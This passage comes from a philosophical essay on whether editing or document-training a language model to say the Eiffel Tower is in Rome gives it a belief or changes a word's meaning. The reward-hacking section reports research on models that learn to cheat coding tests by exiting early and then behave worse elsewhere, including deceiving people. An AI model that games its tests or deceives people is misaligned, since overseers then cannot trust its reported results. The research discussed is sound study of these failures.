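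This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the claim as false, but the training seems to have weakened the signal for falsehood in general. For a separate set of false statements placed in the system prompt outside the slot, the average fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. A model that had become worse at recognizing false statements would also show few of these words, whether or not it believed the claim.

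The belief also seems short-lived, since the trained model acts on the claim about Apple only while the claim is in its prompt. The model resembles an official who treats everything in her daily briefing as fact and forgets each briefing overnight. She could sincerely believe what she reads, but the lasting change in her is her trust in the briefing. Training likewise changed how the model treats one source of claims, without teaching it anything about Apple.

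### Blurring the line between real and invented things

Training a model to believe one false claim can make it more ready to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues, which asks whether something is real or fictional and begins the answer with "It is". The score is

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

where P is the probability the model gives to each word as the next one. The researchers averaged it over several wordings. They used 24 things they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, and 24 famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. They matched each with a real thing of the same type. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

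| | Invented things | Real things matched with them | Famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8 | 94.6 | 0.2 |
| Document training on one claim | 34.3 | 96.3 | 6.3 |
| Prompt-conditioned training | 11.6 | 95.8 | 0.9 |

The second row averages results from 25 models, each trained on a different claim. The models still classified real things as real and mostly classified famous fiction as fictional, but they had become much less confident that orrenite and the other inventions were fictional. Their answers about the inventions still leaned towards "fictional" on average, and the test didn't let them reason before answering.

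Learning that bakers use hotter ovens is no reason to think that orrenite exists. So besides adding the chosen belief and what follows from it, document training seems to make the model more credulous, perhaps because the documents present invented people, places and events as fact. Some of the model's apparent belief in the chosen claim could come from this credulity.

Greater credulity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the training also had a specific effect on the claim it taught. After reading that claim, a document-trained model had an average of only 0.006 words like "false" in its middle layers. For claims the researchers had implanted in other models, the average was 0.324. That is lower than the original model's 0.53, as one would expect if the model had become more credulous, but far higher than for its own claim.

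### An implanted belief and later learning

A belief should affect how someone interprets new experience. For instance, a nurse who believes an alarm is faulty will learn something different from hearing it than a nurse who thinks it works. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would similarly affect what a model learned from later training.

They used reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, such as making a program exit before any of its tests run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in other situations too, for example by deceiving people. Earlier work had found that this can be prevented by saying in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but its other behaviour stays much the same.

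Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same message beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, containing the claim that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The training seemed to instil the belief. The model expressed it when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it when challenged and judged its own cheating less harshly.

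Then they trained the model on coding problems where it could cheat. It ended up behaving worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those of the other cheating models. A statement in the prompt did prevent the wider bad behaviour in models that had not seen the documents.

In another case, training on documents did affect later learning. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. When this model then learned to cheat, it began to cite consequences much more often in its answers to ethical questions. The original model showed no such change when it learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as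 a link between cheating and bad character.

The model trained on the inverse-cube law could also still recognise that law as false. Switching off part of an edited network often restores the original answer. In all these cases, some of what the model learned earlier seems to survive alongside what it learned later.

It is less clear that the model failed to believe the implanted claim. The experiment covers one model and one set of coding problems, and the documents are few compared with the original training data. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is also partly a value judgement, so the result might not hold for a factual claim about ovens or towers. And a belief might not control the effects of later training, which adjusts weights according to a score without requiring the model to consider what its cheating implies about itself. People also pick up habits that conflict with their sincere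 beliefs. Still, a sentence in the prompt had an effect that 56,000 documents did not, although the model trained on those documents had passed tests of direct questioning, generality and robustness. Passing those tests therefore doesn't guarantee that an implanted claim will have all the effects one would expect of a belief.

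## Has the edited word changed its meaning?

If a word means what it does because of the inferences it takes part in, there seems to be a quick argument for the meaning reading:

1. A word's conceptual role in a model determines what it means there.
2. The edit changes the conceptual role of "Eiffel Tower". From "She is at the Eiffel Tower", the model used to infer "She is in Paris", and it now infers "She is in Rome".
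3. So the edit changes what "Eiffel Tower" means in the model.

The second step is hard to deny if a role includes every inference the model is disposed to make. But the first two steps don't entail the third. A student's marks determine her degree class, yet she can gain a mark in one exam without moving up a class. Similarly, a word's role could determine its meaning even if several slightly different roles give the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) points out that arguments like this need the further assumption that any change in what determines a meaning also changes the meaning.

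Some philosophers reject that assumption. *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block, 1996) reports David Lewis's suggestion that something can fill a role by fitting most of it. For example, when three inferences are closely tied to the word "if", a word that fits any two of them could still mean "if". By this standard, "Eiffel Tower" would probably keep its meaning after the edit, as long as the model still treats it as the name of an iron tower of a certain height that Gustave Eiffel's company built.

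To reach the conclusion, then, one has to say which changes in a word's role also change its meaning.

### If every inference counts

On the holistic version of the theory, any change in a word's links to other words changes its meaning, and the effects spread from word to word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a chain that runs from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia". After the Eiffel Tower edit, "Rome" has a new link to the tower and "Paris" has lost one, so their meanings change too, along with those of "Italy", "France" and eventually every other word in the model. This happens even if the model makes no further inferences from the edit, because the other words are still linked to a name whose meaning has changed.

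A much smaller edit, such as correcting the number of steps in the tower, would also change the meaning of every word, as would learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo.

Fodor and LePore take this as an objection to holism, because if holism were true, nobody could change her mind. In Block's example, someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it, but what she now denies isn't what she used to believe. Two people couldn't disagree about Bernini either. Holism also causes a problem for reasoning, because reaching a new conclusion changes the roles of the words in it. If a model worked out that the Eiffel Tower was in Italy, "Eiffel Tower" would mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion, which would make the argument invalid.

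Gilbert Harman, a leading defender of conceptual role semantics, accepted that there is no sharp line between changing a belief and changing a meaning. On his view, nobody who changes her mind means exactly what she meant before, and when we say that two people mean the same thing by a word, we are only saying that they mean similar things. Quine, Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam went further and rejected the distinction between disagreeing with someone and changing the subject, which the objection takes for granted.

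Harman could still use translation to explain why we ordinarily say that some words have changed their meaning. On his account, a word has a new meaning if the best overall translation from the old usage to the new one replaces it with a different expression. In the edited model, the best translation of the old "Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly the new "Eiffel Tower", provided the edit left most of the model's other answers about the tower unchanged. So even a holist can say that the name has kept its meaning in the ordinary sense.

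If holism is true, the edit does change the word's meaning, but only in the sense that hearing the football results also changes the meanings of a person's words. The meaning reading is then no longer an alternative to the belief reading.

### If only some inferences count

The selective version, which philosophers call molecularism, counts only meaning-constitutive inferences, such as the one from "dentist" to tending other people's teeth.

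The tower's location doesn't seem to be part of what "Eiffel Tower" means. A child can understand the name well enough to ask which city the tower is in. If engineers moved the tower to Rome, newspapers could report the move without explaining that they were using the name in a new way. So on the selective version, the edit changes a belief but not the name's meaning. However, "10 Downing Street" is an address, so an edit that put 10 Downing Street in Rome might well change what those words mean in the model.

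It is harder to say which inferences do give "Eiffel Tower" its meaning. The inference to "is a tower" is a candidate, but it also holds for Tokyo Tower. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) raises the same problem about "cat" and "dog". If only inferences that look like matters of definition count, such as the one to "animal", the two words have the same meaning. To distinguish the two towers' names by their roles, we would have to include something distinctive about each tower, and its city is an obvious choice. A defender of the selective version could instead say that the names refer to different things, but would then have to give up the claim that role alone determines meaning.

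Even if philosophers agreed on which inferences constitute the meanings of English words, something in the network would have to distinguish those inferences from the rest. High probability isn't enough, because a model may give "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as high a probability as "The Eiffel Tower is a tower." ROME's penalty on "essence drift" singles out one kind of inference, but only because Meng and colleagues designed it to. Asking the model whether someone who denied that vixens are female would be misusing the word may not settle this either, because the model might only repeat what people have written about definitions, and edited models can recite a definition without using the word accordingly.

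David Chalmers has argued that there must be a principled way to identify changes of meaning, because only such changes could explain some obvious exceptions to the rules for revising beliefs. For instance, it would normally be irrational to stop agreeing that whales are mammals without learning anything new, but not if you had decided to use "mammal" differently. Topey rejects this argument and thinks a principled criterion is hard to find. Even if Chalmers is right about people, his argument is little help with edited models. An edited model also changes its answer without new evidence, but the cause is that someone rewrote its weights, so the lack of a good reason for the change doesn't show that the word has a new meaning.

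Holists sometimes argue that if there is no principled line between inferences that fix meaning and those that don't, all of them must fix it. Block calls this a fallacy, since the lack of a principled line between bald people and others doesn't make everyone bald. So it could be true that only some inferences fix meaning, even if nobody can say exactly which. But this view would support reading the Eiffel Tower edit as a change of meaning only if inferences about the tower's location helped fix the meaning of its name, and there is little reason to think they do.

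### Are definitions harder to edit?

The inferences that constitute a word's meaning might be the ones that are hardest to change. If nothing could mean "vixen" without a link to "female", an edit to that link should either fail or destroy the word's meaning. Some claims do resist change, as the inverse-square law of gravity did in document training.

Quine's account of belief explains this resistance differently. He compared our beliefs to a web. Those near the edge, such as the belief that there is milk in the fridge, depend closely on experience and are easy to give up. Those near the centre, such as logic and basic science, support so many others that we would rather change almost anything else. But we could revise any belief with enough reason.

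Kim and Thorne illustrate this with the orbit of Uranus, which didn't match the predictions of Newton's laws. Astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match, they tried the same explanation, but there was no such planet, and physicists eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. Scientists had held on to Newton's laws for two centuries because so much depended on them, not because the laws were true by definition.

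Resistance to editing could therefore show only that a claim is central to what a model has learned. Ranking claims by resistance might even put them in the wrong order for how closely they are tied to a word's meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" must appear in some form in a huge number of training documents, while "A vixen is a female fox" is much rarer. If the first is harder to edit, that is no reason to think that being in Paris is more a part of the meaning of "the Eiffel Tower" than being female is of "vixen".

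A better experiment would compare definitions with ordinary facts to which the model assigns the same probability before the edit, since Ge and colleagues found that less probable claims are usually harder to insert. If definitions were still harder to change, that would be some evidence that they have a special status. A follower of Quine could reply that probability is a poor measure of centrality, and that the definitions might be connected to more of the model's other beliefs. The experimenter would then also have to match the claims by how many other beliefs they are connected to.

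It is also unclear whether models have a stable centre of this kind. In Kim and Thorne's tests, whether a model protected a general fact depended on how they asked the question. Of the Flan-T5 models, the largest protected general facts more often than the smallest when choosing the best explanation (83% of cases against 61%), but much less often when choosing which statement to revise (7% against 81%).

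### If meaning changes by degree

Block (1986) considers two people, only one of whom would infer "dangerous" from "tiger". He asks whether they mean different things by the word, and whether it would be more serious if they differed over the inference from "tiger" to "animal". He doesn't think conceptual role semantics can settle this by distinguishing definitions from other truths. He suggests thinking in terms of a "multidimensional gradient of similarity of meaning" instead of asking whether two meanings are the same.

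Block compares this with replacing the concept of belief with degrees of belief. An author may believe every sentence in her book and still believe that the book contains a mistake. This looks like a contradiction if she must either believe or disbelieve each claim, but not if her confidence comes in degrees. If she is 99% sure of each of 300 independent claims, she should be only about 5% sure that all of them are true.

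On the graded version, the Eiffel Tower edit changes the meaning of the name a little, and an edit that made "saffron" mean cube would change that word's meaning much more. It is hard to say how much meanings change, though. Block admitted in 1996 that nobody had specified the dimensions along which they are supposed to vary.

*Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) proposes a way to measure similarity using models that represent each word as a vector. In the simplest such model, each number in a word's vector is the number of times a particular other word appears near it. Words with similar uses therefore have vectors that are close together.

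Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute change, in which a word's vector moves to a new position, from differential change, in which its distances from other words' vectors change. If all the vectors rotate together, every position can change while the distances stay the same. They argue that only differential change matters to meaning.

They tested this by building a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then adding a short story by Ernest Hemingway of under 1,500 words. The similarity scores for "know" changed slightly (its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but its nine closest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass", which Stein used only twice and Hemingway five times, moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter". Hemingway's story is set in a café, so this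 looks like a real difference in how the two writers used the word.

One could apply the same idea to an edited model. ROME doesn't alter the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network, so the comparison has to use hidden states from after the edited layer. An experimenter could take the state at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", average it over many sentences, and do the same for a list of other names. She would then calculate how similar the tower's vector is to each of the others, before and after the edit. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

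s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors have three dimensions, and "Louvre" is (1, 0, 0), "Colosseum" is (0, 1, 0) and "Tokyo Tower" is (0, 0, 1). Before the edit, "Eiffel Tower" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), fairly close to "Louvre" and closer still to "Tokyo Tower". The edit moves it to (0, 0.6, 0.8) and leaves the others where they are. Now suppose that further training had instead rotated all four vectors, turning each (x, y, z) into (−y, x, z). This would also move "Eiffel Tower" to (0, 0.6, 0.8). The table gives the similarity of "Eiffel Tower" to each of the other names.

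| | Before | After the edit | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tokyo Tower | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The vector for "Eiffel Tower" has moved a distance of about 0.85 in both cases, so the absolute change is the same. But the edit has changed its similarities to the other names by an average of (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.4, while the rotation hasn't changed them at all, so only the edit has produced differential change.

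The average depends heavily on which names the experimenter compares. If she added nine more towers with the same vector as Tokyo Tower, the average would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the edit would be the same. This is a version of an old objection to similarity, which Fodor and LePore pressed. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a theory of meaning has to say which respects count.

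The average also doesn't indicate what kind of change took place. If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, its name should become less closely associated with the Louvre and more closely with the Colosseum. The same would happen if "Eiffel Tower" became the name of a different tower in Rome. Looking at the comparisons one by one would be more informative. If the name stayed close to "Gustave Eiffel" and "1889", it would seem to still refer to the same tower, now in a new place. If it moved away from them too, a new meaning would be more plausible.

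Even then, these vectors reflect associations as well as inferences. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" may be close together because both appear in similar sentences, even though the inferences the two words support often contradict each other.

Critics also ask how similar two meanings must be for people to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues reply that understanding may come in degrees, or that we could find out by seeing when people complain. In their example, someone says he likes peas, and the misunderstanding is discovered at dinner when his host serves marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. But if an edited model sent a tourist to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, the tourist would complain in the same way whether the edit had changed the name's meaning or the model's belief about the tower.

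### Where the name comes from

So far the role of "Eiffel Tower" has consisted of one model's dispositions. On the version that Arai and Tsugawa take from Brandom, it consists of the inferences speakers ought to make. People can be wrong about gold's atomic number without changing what they should infer about it. Similarly, editing GPT-J doesn't change what anyone ought to infer about the Eiffel Tower. So if the same standards apply to the model's words, its new answer breaks a rule for using the name rather than creating a new one. On this version, step 2 of the argument is false.

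Externalists about reference make a more basic objection, that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to whatever lies at the start of a chain of uses, in which each speaker picks up the name from others. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition. Even before anyone knew chemistry, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to the other liquid on Twin Earth. People on both planets drew the same inferences using the word, so those inferences couldn't have determined what it referred to.

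In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this to language models. They imagine that Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved arithmetic to be incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model gets its names from text with the same kind of history.

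If this is right, "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the tower in Paris after the edit, because rewriting a weight matrix doesn't change where the name came from. The edited model's sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is therefore false. The model is also in a much better position than Luke, since most of its other answers about the tower may still be true.

Cappelen and Dever say in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that what a symbol refers to doesn't depend on how it fits into a network's calculations. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that even a very simple program can produce a word that refers to Shakespeare if it copies the word from text in which someone used it to refer to him.

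Tyler Burge extended externalism to errors about definitions. In his best-known example, a patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, not that he had been using the word for some other condition. This supports treating an edited definition of "publisher" as a false belief about publishers.

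A mistake can sometimes give a name a new reference. "Madagascar" once named part of mainland Africa, but Marco Polo misunderstood it, and European travellers then used it for the island. The Eiffel Tower edit, however, provides no other tower for the name to refer to. If the engineer had made the edit to introduce "Eiffel Tower" as the name of a particular building in Rome, the model's new use of the name would trace back to that building.

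The edit that made "saffron" behave like "cube" is a harder case. The word's history goes back to the spice, but if the editing model copied part of the vector for "cube" into the vector for "saffron", that part comes from training on sentences about cubes. Externalists could say that the word still refers to the spice and that the model is wrong about how many faces saffron has, or that the word now refers to cubes. Their answer depends on whether they think reference follows the history of the word or of the vector. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) identifies a similar gap in Kripke's approach as others have applied it to language models. That approach doesn't explain how links between words and things become embeddings and weights.

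Some also doubt that a model's words refer at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that reference also depends on speakers' intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to use a name as others do, and they leave open whether models have one. If models need such intentions and lack them, "Eiffel Tower" had no reference in the model before or after the edit, so the edit didn't change its reference.

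Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether a speaker must be ready to draw some appropriate inferences in order to refer to something. For example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still infer that an elm is a tree. If speakers must meet this requirement, an edit could stop a name from referring by destroying nearly all of its links to other words, but an edit that changed only the tower's city would not.

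### Two components of meaning

Defenders of conceptual role semantics can accept all this about reference and say that meaning has a second component. In Block's version, this is the word's conceptual role inside the speaker's head, which he calls narrow meaning. Narrow meaning is supposed to explain, for example, how believing something of Hesperus differs from believing it of Phosphorus, although both names refer to Venus.

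Narrow meaning also helps explain why people act alike. Block imagines that his trousers are on fire and that he jumps into a swimming pool because he believes that water puts out fires. His double on Twin Earth jumps into a pool too. The double's word "water" refers to a different liquid but has the same narrow meaning as Block's.

In the edited model, "Eiffel Tower" would still refer to the tower in Paris, but its narrow meaning would be different, which would explain why the model gives directions past the Colosseum. Step 3 of the argument would then be true of one component of meaning, provided a change of this size in the term's role counts as a change in narrow meaning.

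But narrow meaning seems to change whenever anyone learns something. To argue for this, Block imagines two communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whiskey. Two identical ten-year-olds, one in each community, know nothing about grug that would distinguish the two drinks, so the word has the same narrow meaning for both. By the age of twelve, each has learned what grug is, and the narrow meanings differ, even though the children have only picked up ordinary information. So if the Eiffel Tower edit changes the narrow meaning of the name, it may do so only in the way that learning any ordinary fact does.

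Fodor and LePore ask what ties a word's narrow meaning to its reference. If the two are independent, a word could have the same narrow meaning as "water" but refer to the number four. Harman avoids the problem by not separating them. In the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he says that a conceptual role already includes relations to things in the world, both past and future. On his view, the role of "Eiffel Tower" includes its connection with the tower in Paris, and the edit doesn't change that connection.

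A limited mismatch between the components occurs whenever someone has a false belief. Luke thinks Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he is still thinking of Peano. On the two-component theory, the edited model could likewise make inferences that suit a tower in Rome while its use of "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the one in Paris. Its statement before the edit would then be true, and its new statement would be false of the same tower. The two statements would contradict each other, as they must if the edit has changed the model's belief.

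## Does the edited model hold a new belief?

Even if "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the tower in Paris after an edit, the edited model may not believe that the tower is in Rome. People can remember and repeat a sentence without believing it. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, describes remembering a line from a Chekhov play, "Balzac was married in Berditchev". He would have answered "Berditchev" if someone had offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac married, but he didn't count this among his beliefs. An edited model could likewise reliably answer "Rome" without believing that the tower is there.

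Philosophers usually expect a belief to guide what someone says and does, not just to produce the right words on demand, and to fit reasonably well with their other beliefs. They also count a false belief as a mistake, unlike a daydream that doesn't match reality.

### Truth as the standard

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a state that represents the world is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, you have made a mistake, even if the belief gives you more confidence in the kitchen. Merely imagining that you are the head chef would not be a mistake.

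They argue that a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, has no such states. Its internal states work properly if they help predict the next word. An accurate picture of the world may help, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the model would not be defective for using it. Such a model can still carry a great deal of information without knowing anything, just as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife.

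Further training on people's ratings can change this. If raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the function of helping it give true answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained this way can have beliefs. They concede that raters reward what they think is true, and that this may not tie the model's states closely enough to truth itself.

Many editing experiments used pretrained models that had no training for truthfulness, such as GPT-2, GPT-J and the small model that Hase and colleagues trained on an artificial world. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, no edit could have given these models a false belief, however consistent their answers were afterwards, but the same edit might give a chatbot one.

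It is doubtful that the line falls exactly there. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth in some matters as a by-product. They are answering the claim that a text predictor can't track the truth. Hofweber and colleagues don't make that claim, but the comparison raises a difficulty for their view too. If truth can be the standard for human beliefs even though evolution selected only for reproduction, it isn't obvious why it can't be the standard for some states of a model trained only to predict text.

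The model also doesn't adopt an edited state in response to evidence. Hofweber and colleagues describe an edit as an external change to the model, not a rational process, but they add that the model ought to be coherent afterwards, however it reached its new state. This seems right, because a man who thinks he is Napoleon after a blow to the head has a false belief, even though he never had a reason for it. So if a model has beliefs at all, the way an edit works doesn't prevent the result from being one.

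### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of credence, or strength of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and compute

cr(p) = A(p) / (A(p) + D(p))

A(p) is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "sure", and D(p) is the total probability of replies that disagree. The formula leaves out all other replies, so a model that often avoids the question doesn't get a low credence for that reason alone.

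Suppose we ask an edited model whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing and 0.2 to disagreeing. Its credence that the tower is in Rome is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When we ask whether the tower is in Paris, it gives 0.65 to agreeing and 0.35 to disagreeing, so its credence is 0.65. The tower can't be in both cities, so the two credences should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.4.

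We can show that this is a defect by measuring how far the credences are from the truth. The Brier score is the sum of (v − cr)² over the claims, where cr is the credence in a claim and v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. The table compares the model's credences with a pair that adds up to 1.

| Where the tower really is | Score for credences of 0.75 (Rome) and 0.65 (Paris) | Score for credences of 0.55 (Rome) and 0.45 (Paris) |
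|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.485 | 0.405 |
| Paris | 0.685 | 0.605 |
| Somewhere else | 0.985 | 0.505 |

The second pair is closer to the truth wherever the tower is. The philosopher James Joyce proved more generally that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts are. So a model ought to have coherent credences if its standard is truth, but it doesn't need them if it only predicts text, because the text it learned from contradicts itself.

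However, Hofweber and colleagues don't make coherence a condition of having credences. On their account, the model in the example is irrational but does believe to some extent that the tower is in Rome.

Their measure can give a different result from the usual test of an edit, which checks whether the model completes a sentence with the new object. In the artificial world, the edited model named Grace Stone Coates's new university but wouldn't accept the new claim as true. The edit passed the usual test, but a measure based on agreement might well give the claim a low credence. Their measure also works only if a model's answers express what it believes, so it wouldn't work on a model that lies.

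### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model's answers alone can show what it believes. One can test a person's belief by offering her a choice between a dollar if the tower is in Rome and a dollar if it is in Paris. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it, but experimenters can examine and alter everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, some way the model marks a claim as true or false and uses the mark to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

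Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. This applies to the model's beliefs as a whole, so a single false claim about the Eiffel Tower doesn't violate it, and a model still gets most other things right after one ROME edit. But GPT-J got hardly any unrelated facts right after thousands of ROME edits in a row, and explaining its answers by what it believed would then be of little use.

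Coherence requires more of the edit itself, because the representation should stay the same when the wording changes but the content doesn't, and it should extend to combinations of claims. If a model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Judged by the model's answers, a ROME edit does well on paraphrases that keep the subject's name and badly on reversals, though unedited models have trouble with reversals too.

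Uniformity means that the model should represent truth in the same way across subjects. A probe trained to separate true from false statements about other subjects should therefore classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true after the edit. ROME does not ensure this. It searches for a new value that makes "Rome" more probable as the next word, but does not check how the model represents the finished sentence.

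But if the probe classified the sentence as false, the fault might be in the probe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60%. Other researchers found that the direction marking truth in a model's activations can differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. So even an unedited model may have no uniform representation of truth for the edit to match.

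The last criterion, use, requires the representation to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, it was using that state as a belief.

A ROME edit is an intervention of this kind, so we know that the new state affects the model's answers. It affects more than one answer, since the edited model also gives directions past the Colosseum. But a belief should also combine with what someone wants. Suppose a tourist tells the model that she has one free afternoon in Paris and can't leave the city, and asks whether to visit the Louvre or the Eiffel Tower. If the model believes that the tower is in Rome, it should recommend the Louvre and explain that the tower is too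 far away. If it only associates the tower more strongly with Rome, it may recommend the tower and mention some Roman sights on the way.

The edit therefore works best when the model has to use the new claim or respond to ordinary paraphrases of it, and worst when the model has to connect the claim with other information.

### An older brother in Cleveland

Dennett devised a thought experiment about a belief without such connections. A surgeon who can read and rewrite the brain tries to give a man called Tom the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

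If the operation has left Tom's reason intact, he is astonished to hear himself say that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and he takes it back because he has no older brother. If it has damaged his reason, he keeps repeating the claim, although he can't name this brother and denies knowing anything about him. He may even say that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland.

Dennett concludes that the surgeon hasn't given Tom the belief in either case. To do so, the surgeon would have to wire in many other beliefs that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many. If Tom just keeps repeating the sentence, he has something more like a tumour that makes him assent to it.

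Dennett mentions another possibility in a footnote, that Tom might unconsciously invent other beliefs to support the new one. In a recorded talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, he describes a patient who answers that his brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. Dennett says that in that case the surgeon has wired in something that generates a whole set of beliefs.

Edited models have behaved in all these ways. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert a false result for the Kansas abortion vote. When they told the model to answer from common sense, it went back to the true result, much as Tom takes back his claim. The model that still called "the famous tower in Paris" the Eiffel Tower, and then added that the tower was in Rome, is more like Tom when he says he is an only child with a brother. When ROME edited a model to say that Pierre Curie was a doctor, the model also gave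 him a medical colleague and credited him with the first vaccine, which resembles the invention of Alfonso.

Invented details are weaker evidence of belief in a language model than in a person. A model can continue almost any text plausibly, so it could also invent a medical career for Curie if the prompt were the opening of a novel. One could test for belief by asking about Curie's colleagues in several separate conversations. If the model named Lister each time, it would have something like a settled picture of Curie's life. Different names would mean it was only making up whatever suited the latest sentence.

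The Eiffel Tower edit also has an advantage over Tom's operation. Tom knows nothing about his new brother, whereas the model already has information about Rome and about the tower's height and builder, so its claim that the tower is in Rome has some support from the start. But the model has no account of how the tower got there, and it still has a good deal of information that places the tower in Paris.

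Dennett would say that a model that is too incoherent doesn't have the belief at all, and Herrmann and Levinstein attribute a similar view to Donald Davidson. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model could have the belief and be irrational. Dennett allows for small inconsistencies, since everyone has some, but doesn't say how many are too many. The problem also arises for real memory loss, as in Stephen Stich's example of Mrs T, who can still repeat a sentence about an assassination after forgetting nearly everything connected with it.

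Dennett's argument suggests inserting the supporting beliefs as well. Document training comes close to this, and the claims it implants survive questioning much better than direct edits do.

### Different beliefs for different cues

People also contradict themselves without losing their beliefs. David Lewis reported that he once believed three things about Princeton that can't all be true: that the railway ran roughly north to south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. On the train, he points along the tracks when asked which way is north. On Nassau Street, he points across the street. Whenever he goes from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on, as if the two were parallel.

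No single consistent map of Princeton would explain everything he does. Egan therefore recommends dropping the assumption that all of a person's beliefs are "always on". On this view, called fragmentation, different situations call up separate bodies of belief. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Robert Stalnaker used the idea to explain why people don't know everything that follows from their beliefs. In one of Egan's examples, a power cut turns off someone's television, so he goes upstairs to check his email on a computer. He knows that computers need electricity, but he doesn't use that knowledge when he decides what to do.

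Fragmentation is the best defence of the belief reading. On this view, the edited model can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given one kind of prompt and that it is in Paris when given another. Both beliefs have definite content and concern the same tower. Fragmentation would also explain why the model misses consequences of the edit, since it may have the information it needs but fail to use it.

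Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show how to describe such a state of mind. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't remember who lives in 23-H when asked that directly. Similarly, an ordinary phone book lets you quickly find a number from a name, but not a name from a number.

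Elga and Rayo list the situations in which someone might need a piece of information, together with the information she can use in each. They call the result an access table. One for the edited model might begin like this:

| Prompt | What the model uses |
|---|---|
| Names the Eiffel Tower and asks where it is or how to get there | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome |
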